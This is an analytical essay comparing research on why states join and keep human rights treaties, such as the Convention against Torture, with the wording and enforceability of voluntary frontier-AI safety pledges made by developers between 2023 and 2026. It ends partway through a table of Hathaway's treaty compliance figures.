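# Human Rights Treaty Compliance and What It Predicts about Voluntary AI Safety Pledges

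## What human rights treaties and AI safety pledges ask of their signers

Human rights treaties are agreements in which states promise to respect certain rights of the people under their authority. Most governments have joined most of the main treaties, but many have changed their conduct little. Egypt voluntarily joined the United Nations Convention against Torture in 1986 and has never left. In 1996, the committee of experts that oversees the convention concluded that Egypt's security forces tortured people systematically. The committee reached the same conclusion in 2017, after a second inquiry.

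Since 2023, the leading AI developers have publicly promised to test their most capable systems for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and, in one text, to hold back a system whose risks they cannot contain. No law required these pledges when the companies made them. Political scientists have spent more than twenty years measuring how far states keep their promises in human rights treaties. Whether their findings can predict anything about AI developers depends first on how similar the two kinds of promise are.

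### How a state joins, and what it takes on

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First a minister or ambassador signs, which shows that the government intends to proceed toward ratification and obliges it in the meantime not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The state later ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, formally accepting it as legally binding. The gap can be long. The United States signed the women's rights convention in 1980 and has still not ratified it. A state can also join without signing first, as Egypt did with the torture convention, and is then equally bound.

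A state may attach a reservation when it joins a treaty, stating that it rejects a provision or accepts it only in part. International law prohibits reservations that contradict the treaty's purpose, but no court routinely strikes them down, and some are very broad. When Saudi Arabia ratified the women's convention in 2000, it declared that it was not bound by any term that conflicts with the norms of Islamic law. Several European governments objected, but Saudi Arabia remained a party and kept its reservation.

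Three treaties carry most of the research.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, is the broadest of these treaties. It covers the rights to life, a fair trial, free speech, assembly and the vote, and it forbids torture and arbitrary detention. Each party must respect these rights, pass any laws needed to put them into effect and give victims of violations a remedy. In a public emergency, a government may suspend some of these obligations, but never the ban on torture.

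The 1984 Convention against Torture (CAT) sets out that ban in detail. An official commits torture by intentionally inflicting severe physical or mental pain or suffering for a purpose such as getting a confession or punishing someone. Pain that another person inflicts with an official's consent also counts. Parties must make torture a crime, investigate allegations promptly, keep statements obtained under torture out of court, and refuse to send anyone to a country where they would probably be tortured. Neither war nor an order from a superior justifies torture.

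The 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) requires parties to write equality into their laws and remove discrimination from politics, education, work, health care and marriage. They must also try to change customs that rest on the idea that one sex is inferior. A police force could in principle stop torturing people immediately, but customs take time to change, so it is much harder to say when a party has broken this last promise.

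Each treaty has a treaty body, a committee of 10 to 23 part-time independent experts elected by the member states. The committees work mainly from the states' own reports. Every party must periodically describe what it has done to carry out the treaty, and the committee questions its delegates and publishes recommendations. Individuals can complain to a committee only if their state has separately agreed to allow it. The torture committee can open an inquiry on its own initiative, as it did twice with Egypt, unless the state opted out when it joined, but its experts may visit only with that state's agreement.

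None of the committees can fine a government, free a prisoner or order sanctions. States can sometimes take each other to the International Court of Justice, and this occasionally works. In 2012 the court found, on a complaint from Belgium, that Senegal had breached the torture convention by failing to bring a case against Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, who was living in Dakar. A special court in Senegal convicted him four years later. Such suits are rare because other governments lose little when a government tortures its own citizens, and they can hardly retaliate by torturing their own. When a country breaks a trade agreement, by contrast, its partners lose money and can respond by raising their own tariffs.

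### Keeping a promise and changing because of it

Compliance is conduct that matches what a promise requires, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the change in conduct that the promise caused. A signer can comply for reasons unrelated to the promise, or improve its conduct because of the promise and still not comply.

Iceland abolished the death penalty in 1928. In 1991 it ratified a protocol to the ICCPR whose parties promise not to execute anyone. Iceland has complied ever since, but the protocol has had no effect on its executions because it was already executing no one.

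Japan is the reverse case, where the treaty was effective but the country did not fully comply. To ratify CEDAW in 1985, the government changed the nationality law so that mothers as well as fathers could pass on citizenship, and introduced the country's first law on equal opportunity at work. But in that law it only asked employers to make an effort towards equal treatment in hiring and promotion. It also still required married couples to share one surname, a rule the CEDAW committee was again urging Japan to change in 2024.

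Compliance is easier to observe than effectiveness because it requires only comparing a party's conduct with the text it signed. Judging effectiveness also requires estimating what the party would have done without the promise, which nobody can observe directly. There is little doubt that Egypt breached the convention, but this does not show that the convention had no effect, because Egypt's police might have tortured more people without it.

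### Five collective pledges by AI developers

Companies have made five main collective pledges on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), four at a government's invitation and the latest at a king's.

| Pledge | Date | Signers | Main duties | Deadline | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | 7 companies, 15 by September 2023 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, share information on risks, report capabilities and limits | None | None | None |
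| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, hold back models that cannot stay below them | February 2025, for the framework | None | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None at signing; later 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor the company hires | None |
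| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | 10 companies and 6 governments on the day | Disclose capabilities and known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", keep a means of shutdown | None | Outside evaluators, "where appropriate" | None |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | Participants, no signers | Ten principles, among them human accountability and caution at the frontier | None | None | None |

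The last column is the same all the way down, so the differences lie in the wording.

The 2023 commitments had eight parts. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, repeats all eight as "current best practices". Some describe conduct that an outsider could look for, such as red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). Others are so broad that almost any company could claim to meet them, such as the commitment to "prioritize research on societal risks". The companies meant the 2023 commitments to last until regulation on the same matters took effect.

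The Seoul pledge added a specific task with a deadline. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. According to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations had joined by that month. The signers also made the most demanding commitment in any of the five pledges, which is, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set. Honouring this commitment could require a company to abandon a finished model.

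The White House Accord uses weaker verbs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and make sure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems found.

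These measures are fairly specific, but the signers did not quite promise to carry them out. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, pointed this out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signers "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. They use "will" only when agreeing to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Under a literal reading, a signer that never hired an auditor would not have broken the pledge. Press reports described a firmer commitment. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described the layers as things that companies "are required to" do, and Mascellino reported that the signers had committed to the measures whether or not they ever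 became law. Anyone who later counts broken promises will have to choose between these readings.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

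Two months later the promise became somewhat firmer. Officials met the six companies on 3 December (SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took its place), and the White House published deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether it "believes" in auditing. The commitment on boards is still softly worded. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January. Stan also notes that the auditors have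 no deadline for finishing their work and that the arrangement remains voluntary.

The Paris Call, published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), mixes firm and loose language within single sentences. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently admits no evaluators could perhaps cite that wording to keep refusing them. On other matters, such as users removing the safeguards from openly published models, developers only "acknowledge" a risk or "recognize" that something is important.

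One line in the Call looks much stronger. All the signers commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. This is a real duty in countries whose authorities have set demanding standards, though the law may impose it anyway, and it requires nothing in countries whose authorities have set none.

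Six governments and ten companies signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the text stayed open for others. The Dutch list from a day later has nine governments, with Britain and Japan among the additions, and nine companies, with Japan's Sakana AI no longer included. The wording also differs slightly between copies. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), and the signers agreed on no common limits to risk.

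The Dumfries House Principles are barely a pledge. They came out of a meeting that King Charles held in Scotland in September 2026 and confidential talks afterwards. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists companies whose people took part, rather than companies that signed. Under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", as quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), and humans must stay in control of it. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, adds that power over the technology should be accountable and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. The foundation describes the principles as values for judging choices and expressly not as a system of regulation. The closest human rights equivalent is the Universal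 Declaration of 1948, which states adopted by a vote and never had to ratify. The declaration shaped later treaties, so a text of this kind can matter a good deal even though it gives an observer almost nothing to check a particular company against.

### What a safety framework is

The Seoul commitments center on the safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Suppose a company worries that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. In its framework, the company sets a threshold, the level of help it would consider dangerous. It then states how and when it will test for that level, what protections must be in place once a model reaches it (such as tighter security around the weights or filters on the model's answers), and what happens if those protections fall short.

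Signers of the Seoul text commit to each of these links. They must define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give examples. They must assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must set out in advance what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. They should set the thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including the company's home government "as appropriate". But each company drafts and chooses its own thresholds, so two signers can comply while holding themselves to very different standards.

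A company may also change its framework. The Seoul text allows this because the science is still developing, and signers commit only to publishing updates with their reasons. Several developers have since changed their frameworks. States have less freedom to change their obligations. The ICCPR has no exit clause, the torture convention requires a year's notice from a state that wants to leave, and no government can rewrite the definition of torture by itself, although a broad reservation can have nearly the same effect.

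Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the Seoul summit opened. Their pledge to publish one by February 2025 was a little like Iceland's promise not to execute anyone, because it committed them to something they were already doing. Their compliance therefore doesn't show what the pledge achieved. A company that wrote its first framework between the summit and the deadline is a better place to look for an effect.

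### The same four steps on both sides

Human rights treaties and AI safety pledges differ in legal force, but before either changes anything, the party must sign it, write the promise into its internal rules, act on those rules, and report on what it did.

For a state, the first step ends with ratification. A company has no close equivalent, because its chief executive's signature takes effect at once, without a parliament's approval or a later stage at which the promise becomes law. The second step is to adopt statutes and police regulations for a state, or a safety framework for a company, along with the staff and money to run it, which are also part of the Seoul commitments. Egypt took this second step at least on paper, since its 2014 constitution makes torture a crime with no time limit on prosecution.

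Egypt failed at the third step, in its police stations and prisons. For a developer, this step means running the tests on the promised schedule and delaying or withholding a model that fails them. Much of this happens inside the company before the public has heard of the model. Torture is also hidden, but its victims can sometimes testify, whereas a skipped safety test has no obvious victim and perhaps only a few employees know about it.

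Both systems leave reporting largely to the party that made the promise. States that join the torture convention are supposed to report every four years, but the convention's committee examined Egypt's fourth report in 2002 and its fifth in 2023. Developers publish their test results and framework updates themselves, and the Seoul text lets them leave out what would increase risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge whether they keep to their frameworks. None of the five pledges sets up a committee to question developers about these explanations, though outsiders have graded the companies' conduct and some governments have begun to write parts of the pledges into law.

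## Theories of why parties sign promises they may not keep

Egypt joined the torture convention, although it could have stayed out, as many other governments that tortured did. Governments that already treat prisoners decently also join, although they have no obvious need to promise to continue. Most theories of why either kind of government joins start from an audience, such as foreign donors, voters or an opposition movement, that wants to know what the government intends but can't find out by asking, because every government would give the same answer.

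### Tying hands and sinking costs

A promise persuades such an audience if a party that did not mean it would lose too much by making it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make their words credible. A leader sinks costs by spending money at the outset that he cannot recover, for instance on mobilising troops. A leader ties his hands by creating a penalty that he suffers only if he fails to follow through. For example, a president who publicly promises to defend an ally has tied his hands if voters would punish him for backing down.

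In Fearon's game models of the two kinds of signal, leaders never bluff in equilibrium. On average they do better by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Tying hands is attractive partly because a leader who keeps his word never suffers the penalty, whereas mobilising troops costs an honest leader as much as a dishonest one. Real leaders sometimes bluff, and Fearon listed as a puzzle why the reasoning that prevents bluffing in the model does not always work in practice.

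Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied the distinction outside military crises, to how institutions might influence states by committing them to something or by letting them send a costly signal. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more mechanisms, costs that a party incurs in instalments and costs that it can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when the costs were low.

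Signing a human rights treaty requires almost no immediate sacrifice from a government. If the signature is a costly signal at all, it must work mainly by tying the government's hands, so its value depends on whether anyone notices a breach and punishes the government for it.

### A signing game

A small game with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. A party, either committed or uncommitted, decides whether to sign a promise. If it signs, it gains 10 if its audience believes the promise. Keeping the promise reduces a committed party's payoff by 4 and an uncommitted party's by 12, perhaps because the uncommitted government's police rely on forced confessions. If a party breaks its promise, outsiders detect the breach with probability *p* and then impose a penalty of 20. A party that does not sign has a payoff of 0.

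A committed party that signs and keeps its promise gets 10 − 4 = 6. An uncommitted party that does the same gets 10 − 12 = −2, so it would rather not sign. Either party can also sign and cheat, which gets it 10 − 20*p* on average.

| Chance of detection (*p*) | Committed party: keep / cheat | Uncommitted party: keep / cheat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 / 8 | −2 / 8 | Both sign, both cheat |
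| 0.3 | 6 / 4 | −2 / 4 | Both sign, only the committed party complies |
| 0.7 | 6 / −4 | −2 / −4 | Only the committed party signs, and it complies |

The uncommitted party signs and cheats whenever the expected penalty, 20*p*, is below 10, so signing separates the two types only if *p* exceeds one half. When *p* is below 0.2, even the committed party cheats, because the expected penalty is smaller than the 4 it would save.

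The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of detection, because the expected penalty is the product of the two. With a penalty of 100, any *p* above one in ten would keep the uncommitted party from signing, but with no penalty even perfect detection would deter nobody. Better detection can only stop the uncommitted party from signing. It never makes that party an honest signer, because the party would lose more by keeping the promise than it would gain from the audience's belief.

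In this game uncommitted parties are all alike, so they all sign or all stay out. Real uncommitted parties differ in what they stand to gain and how well they can hide a breach, so some sign and others do not. Suppose 30 of 100 parties are committed and all 30 sign. If 80% of the other 70 also sign, there are 56 insincere signatures, and 30 of the 86 signers, or 35%, are committed, compared with 30% of all parties. If only 20% of the uncommitted sign, there are 14 insincere signatures, and 30 of the 44 signers, or 68%, are committed.

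A sensible audience would make that calculation, but in the game every signer gains the full 10. Suppose instead that the gain is proportional to the audience's belief. At 35%, signing brings a gain of 3.5, less than the 4 that a committed party gives up to keep its promise, so that party would do better not to sign. At 68%, the gain is 6.8 and signing is still worthwhile. If enough signers are insincere, then, sincere parties can no longer benefit from signing.

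### Free expression and enforcement at home

Scholars disagree about how likely violations of human rights treaties are to be detected and how heavily they are penalized. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2002 that detection and penalties were both close to zero. On this view, a government can express support for a principle by ratifying a treaty and face almost no consequences for violating it. Governments collect "rewards for positions rather than for effects" (Hathaway, quoted in Nielsen and Simmons, *Rewards for Ratification*, 2014). If she is right, a bad human rights record should not deter a government from joining.

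Hathaway complicated this picture in a later paper, *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (2007), arguing that the real risk in joining comes from domestic enforcement. Courts, legislatures and organised citizens can use a treaty against their own government, where they exist and are strong enough. The risk therefore depends on the combination of how far a state's conduct falls short of the treaty and how likely its own institutions are to make it change. A democracy that tortures has a reason to hesitate before joining that a dictatorship lacks. Such democracies are not rare, as Hathaway's data contain 1,051 instances of a democratic state with reported torture in a given year.

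She tested the idea on more than 160 countries with a statistical model that estimates how different factors affect a state's chance of ratifying a treaty in a given year, if it has not already done so. In the most democratic states, each extra point on a three-point torture scale was associated with a roughly 30% lower chance of ratifying the Convention against Torture (CAT). In the least democratic states, it was associated with a roughly 40% higher chance, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Most of her other measures of abuse showed a similar pattern across the main treaties, though one based on unfair trials showed no clear effect on ratification of the civil and political rights covenant (ICCPR).

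The institutions that make a state keep a promise also make it reluctant to give one, much as a higher *p* in the game deters the uncommitted party from signing. Treaty designers therefore risk losing the states whose behavior the treaty would have changed.

Hathaway still expected ratification to bring rewards. These were "collateral" consequences outside the treaty, such as more aid, trade, investment or goodwill, and she reasoned that new governments without a track record had the most to gain from them. Regimes up to ten years old were two to four times as likely as older ones to ratify the main treaties, but this does not show that anyone rewarded them for ratifying. A young government might also join to show its own citizens that it differs from its predecessor, or to make it harder for a successor to revive the old abuses.

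### Shallow promises and honest failures

Human rights treaties are unusual in how openly some parties break them. Scholars of international law more often remark on how well states keep their agreements, even when nobody enforces them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) concluded in *On Compliance* that states generally intend to do what they have promised, and that a breach usually has an innocent explanation. The text may be so ambiguous that honest parties disagree about what it requires, or the government may lack the money, staff or control over its own officials to carry it out. Change may also take longer than the treaty assumed. Scholars call this the managerial view because its proponents would manage breaches through clearer rules, reporting, technical help and dispute settlement, and rely little on punishment.

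This view predicts that breaches will cluster where texts are vague and states are weak, and that help will reduce them more than threats will. It fits some human rights cases well. The women's convention is vague about the duty to change customs, and a poor country's justice ministry may be unable to stop beatings in remote police stations. But it doesn't explain Egypt well, where the security forces that kept torturing people answered to a strong central government. The view is also hard to test, because a government that is unwilling to stop torture has good reason to claim that it is unable to.

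*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) offers a less flattering explanation of states' good record of compliance. States may keep their agreements because the agreements require so little of them. The important measure is a commitment's depth, or how far it requires a party to depart from what it would have done anyway. The deeper the commitment, the more a party gains by breaking it, and the stronger the enforcement has to be.

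The signing game gives the same answer. If a party loses nothing by keeping a promise, as when Iceland promised not to execute anyone, it complies even when nobody is watching. If a deeper promise means the committed party loses 8 by complying instead of 4, it complies only once *p* passes 0.4 instead of 0.2. A list of promises kept is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how deep they were, and a perfect record may show only that the signers chose promises that were easy to keep.

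Both accounts can explain high compliance with little enforcement, but their predictions differ when a promise requires parties to change their behavior more. Under the managerial view, compliance should hold up if parties get enough time and help, while Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expect it to fall unless penalties also rise.

In *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), Vreeland takes the depth argument to imply that governments enter only agreements they already comply with, because they dislike ceding sovereignty. Governments that torture should then stay out of the torture convention. Between 1985 and 1996 this was roughly true of democracies, but dictatorships that tortured were more likely to join than those that didn't.

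### Why dictatorships that torture join the torture convention

Vreeland used two measures of torture. On one, no dictatorship without torture ratified the convention in those years, while dictatorships with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4% a year and those with frequent torture at 5.8%. The pattern was similar on the other measure but weakened at the highest level of torture.

Vreeland argues that legal opposition parties make dictatorships more likely both to torture and to join the convention, and that torture does not itself lead them to join. In a dictatorship with one party or none, everyone knows that dissent brings punishment, so few people dissent and the regime seldom needs to torture anyone. A dictator who relies on this fear does not want to make even a symbolic gesture against torture. Once he legalises other parties, some dissent becomes acceptable, but nobody is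 sure where the limit lies. Some people cross it, and the regime tortures more. The parties also have enough influence to demand concessions, and joining the convention is a small one.

Cameroon illustrates the first half of this argument. Under Paul Biya, torture averaged 2.2 on a five-point scale while the country had a single party, and 4.4 after he legalised others. For dictatorships with little torture in one year, Vreeland's model estimates a 7% chance of a high level the next year without multiple parties and a 14% chance with them. Closed regimes could simply be better at hiding torture, so Vreeland repeated the analysis using only dictatorships that had several parties or later allowed them, since a more open system might bring old abuses to light. The relationship held, though some of the estimates became less certain.

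Dictatorships with several parties signed the convention at two to three times the rate of other dictatorships. Once the model included parties and other factors, the level of torture no longer had a clear effect on signing. The results for ratification were similar, except in the version with the most control variables, where missing data shrank the sample and the effect of parties was no longer statistically significant.

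In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) were unconvinced that dictators sign because opposition parties demand it. They argued that an opposition party would have little reason to demand a convention that does not restrain the dictator. They also argued that torture and opposition parties are too closely correlated in the data for a statistical model to separate their effects reliably. They proposed instead that some dictators sign because they intend to violate the convention and want their opponents to know it.

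The theory requires signing to expose dictators to a penalty, and Hollyer and Rosendorff argue that they face it after losing power. The convention obliges its members to prosecute or extradite alleged torturers found on their territory, so a deposed dictator whose country has joined has fewer safe places to flee. A sitting dictator has little to fear. The expected penalty therefore depends on the chance of losing power, and it is smallest for the rulers most determined to keep it.

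In their model, a government values office at *R* + *C*. The opposition knows *C*, the value it places on office, but not *R*, the extra value this ruler places on power. The government first decides whether to sign. Then it chooses an amount of repression *t* while the opposition chooses an amount of effort *e*, and the government survives with probability *t*/(*t* + *e*). A government that signed suffers an additional penalty *P* if it loses power. Every government signs if *P* is very small, and none does if *P* is very large. In between, only governments with a high *R* sign, so when the opposition sees a signature, it concludes that it faces a ruthless opponent and reduces its effort.

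In the signing game, outsiders were equally likely to catch and punish either party, but in Hollyer and Rosendorff's model the worst offenders face the lowest expected penalty. Signing still separates the types, but the worst offenders are now the more willing to sign, so a signature should make an observer more pessimistic about future compliance.

Hollyer and Rosendorff tested the theory on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996. Regimes that signed the convention, or inherited membership of it, lost power at about half the rate of those outside it, after adjustment for torture, wealth and several other factors. Without the regimes that had only inherited membership, the rate was closer to a third. This matches the theory's prediction of longer survival, but they caution against reading it as cause and effect, since secure rulers might sign for some unrelated reason. The more direct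 evidence is weaker. Deaths in civil wars fell after signing, but this finding rests on the few countries that were at war when they signed. Of 28 estimates for strikes, riots and other unrest, 23 pointed towards a decline, but hardly any were statistically significant.

Timing is also a problem for the theory, because the best illustration of the penalty, the arrest in London of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, happened in 1998, two years after the data end. The theory requires only that dictators foresaw such a risk, and perhaps they did. But Vreeland's figures suggest that they wanted a commitment that carried little risk. Of 122 dictatorships between 1984 and 1996, 38 ratified the convention and only five accepted the optional articles that let its committee hear complaints against them.

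Single cases do little to settle the argument, since both sides cite Chad. It legalised opposition parties in 1992 and joined the convention in 1995, and Vreeland counts it as an example of those parties extracting a concession. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite it too. Chad's president, Idriss Déby, was torturing opponents during an armed rebellion when he signed. He stayed in power, and several rebel groups made peace in 1997.

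The puzzle may be smaller than either side implies. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite Hathaway for a positive link between torture and joining among autocracies, but that link was never statistically significant in her results. In Hollyer and Rosendorff's own data, future signers were about 15 percentage points more likely than other authoritarian regimes to fall in the worst category of one torture measure, and about 5 points more likely to fall in the top two categories of the other. Both differences were only borderline significant. It is therefore safer to conclude only that torture did not keep dictators from joining.

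### What ratifiers receive from abroad

In Vreeland's account, and in Hollyer and Rosendorff's, governments ratify treaties for a domestic audience. Many other writers assumed that the audience was foreign and that governments ratified to obtain aid, trade or approval. Nielsen and Simmons were the first to check whether ratifying governments actually received these things.

They chose the cases where rewards seemed most likely: the ICCPR, the CAT, and the optional part of each that lets individuals complain to its committee. For each ratification, they used the previous five years as a baseline and looked for rewards in the year of ratification and the five years after. They matched each case with a similar case in which a country had not ratified over an equally long period. They did this because countries that ratified the CAT, for example, were already richer and freer and traded more.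 They also controlled for how governments treated people, so that they would not count rewards for better conduct as rewards for ratification.

Aid from Western donors did not clearly rise after any of the four. The estimates ranged from a loss of 66 cents to a gain of $1.25 per inhabitant over six years, all statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nielsen and Simmons tried 448 other versions of the model, and 16 supported some reward. Officials in Norway and Germany, two donors that had ratified most human rights treaties, told them that aid did not depend on ratification. But the data do not rule out a modest reward of up to $2.74 per inhabitant, over a third of the $7.40 that a donor gave on average.

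The only positive results were for trade agreements. Ratifying the ICCPR raised the chance of a new trade agreement with a given partner by 2.5 percentage points over six years, and accepting individual complaints under the CAT raised it by 2.6 points. Ratifying the CAT itself or accepting the ICCPR's complaints procedure had no such effect. Actual trade did not increase. Investment treaties did not become more likely after any of the four commitments, and they became less likely after two, which Nielsen and Simmons could not explain.

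Praise was even scarcer. They searched 34,335 European Union press releases from 1985 to 2010 and found 16 that praised a country for ratifying a human rights treaty. They also came across 31 that criticised a country for violating one. Of 151 US State Department briefings that mentioned a country around the time it ratified, only one alluded to the ratification, and it complained that Cuba was trying to improve its image. In March 2002, a briefing approved of Mexico's efforts against drug trafficking, but when Mexico accepted the ICCPR's complaints procedure four days later, no briefing mentioned it. Ratifiers received no more diplomatic visits than before, and Amnesty International criticised them just as often.

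These results count most against the theory that governments sign to gain rewards from other governments, which includes Hathaway's collateral benefits and her explanation of why new regimes join. The theory could still hold if governments expected rewards that never came, but Nielsen and Simmons reply that governments would have learned not to expect them after a few decades. A narrower version could also be true. Hathaway points out that the European Union offers some countries lower tariffs only if they have ratified certain human rights treaties. A count of new trade agreements would miss this kind of benefit.

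The test does less damage to the idea that governments ratify as a form of free expression, because a government that gives up nothing by signing needs very little in return. Hathaway's argument about domestic enforcement concerns the burden of joining, which the test did not measure. The two theories of dictatorship become more plausible, since they do not rely on foreign rewards, and Nielsen and Simmons themselves recommend looking for the reasons in domestic politics. The test has no bearing on the depth argument or the managerial view, because assessing those requires evidence of what governments do after they ratify.

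These theories predict that when breaches of an AI pledge are hard to detect and carry no penalty, companies will sign whether or not they intend to comply, and will mostly keep the promises that require little of them. With stronger checks and penalties, fewer companies should sign, and signing should be better evidence that a company intends to comply.

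## Statistical studies of conduct before and after ratification

Nobody can observe how Egypt would have treated its prisoners if it had not ratified the torture convention. The nearest substitute is to follow many countries over many years and test whether those that ratified behaved differently from what their wealth, wars and form of government would predict. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) made this comparison for a wide range of treaties, and most later studies either build on its design or criticize it.

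### How researchers turn abuse into numbers

These studies use a panel, a table with one row for each country in each year. Hathaway's panel covered 166 countries from 1960 to 1999 and had 6,474 rows, though no single analysis used them all because some records were missing. Each row gives a score for how the government treated people, whether it had ratified the treaty, and data on other things that affect abuse, such as civil war.

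Nobody can count acts of torture reliably, so researchers grade written reports. Hathaway's team read the torture sections of the US State Department's annual human rights reports and scored each country from 1 to 5. A country scored 1 if there were no allegations, 3 if the report described occasional torture or common beatings, and 5 if it described torture as widespread, routine or frequent. The graders ignored punishments prescribed by a country's own legal system, including those under Sharia. Whether such punishments count as torture is legally disputed, and this choice favoured the governments. A second researcher regraded a fifth of the data, and the two sets of scores agreed well (80% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). Hathaway judged the reports from before 1985 not detailed enough to grade, so her torture scores cover only 1985 to 1998.

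Many other studies use a broader scale of physical integrity, which covers torture, political murder, disappearances and imprisonment for political views. *Justice Lost!* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2007) uses a five-level scale. At level 1, political imprisonment and torture are rare. At level 3, political imprisonment is extensive and political murders may be common. At level 5, terror extends to the whole population.

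These scales are coarse. If a country's police tortured half as many people as the year before but the State Department still called torture widespread, the country would keep its score of 5. The scales also don't record who suffers. OpenGlobalRights' *No single dataset is sufficient for understanding human rights* concedes that CIRI, one of the two best-known data sets, records the total amount of abuse in a country and not its distribution, but defends such data as necessary for comparing countries. Clark and Sikkink's *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* examines CIRI and its main rival, the Political Terror Scale, and advises extra caution in using either to infer change, because the information behind the scores has changed.

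With the panel complete, the researcher fits an equation of roughly this form:

abuse this year = *b* × ratification + *c* × abuse last year + other factors + a constant for each country + a time trend

The coefficient *b* measures how ratifiers' conduct differs from what the rest of the equation would predict. Higher scores mean worse conduct, so a negative *b* means that ratifiers treated people better than predicted. Suppose a country's score falls from 4 to 3 after it ratifies. If similar countries that did not ratify improved just as much over the same years, *b*, the estimated effect of the treaty, is zero.

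Hathaway's other factors included civil and foreign wars, population, democracy, income, trade and dependence on aid. The constant for each country accounts for its lasting differences from the others, so the estimate depends mainly on how each country's conduct changed over time. Without these constants, lasting differences between ratifiers and other countries can look like effects of the treaty.

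Researchers also have to choose how to represent ratification in their models. Hathaway used the number of years since a country ratified, because she expected treaties to work slowly and cumulatively. Others use a yes or no, sometimes with a delay. Since a score of 4 does not mean twice as much torture as a 2, researchers mostly use statistical methods that treat the scores as ranks. The method Hathaway used for most treaties shows the direction of an effect much more readily than its size, so she mainly reports direction.

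### Ratifiers' records and the effect of ratifying

Before estimating any effects, Hathaway compared the average scores of countries that had ratified a treaty with those of countries that had not. Lower scores are better on every measure selected here from her results.

| Treaty | Measure | Ratifiers | Non-ratifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Genocide, 0 to 5 | 0.074 | 0.093 |
| Convention against Torture (CAT) | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 2.76 |
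| Civil and political rights covenant (ICCPR) | Unfair trials, 1 to 4 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| ICCPR | Lack of civil liberty, 1 to 7 | 3.77 | 4.66 |
| 1953 Convention on the Political Rights of Women | Men's share of parliament | 91% | 93% |
| Inter-American torture convention | Torture, 1 to 5 | 3.26 | 2.96 |

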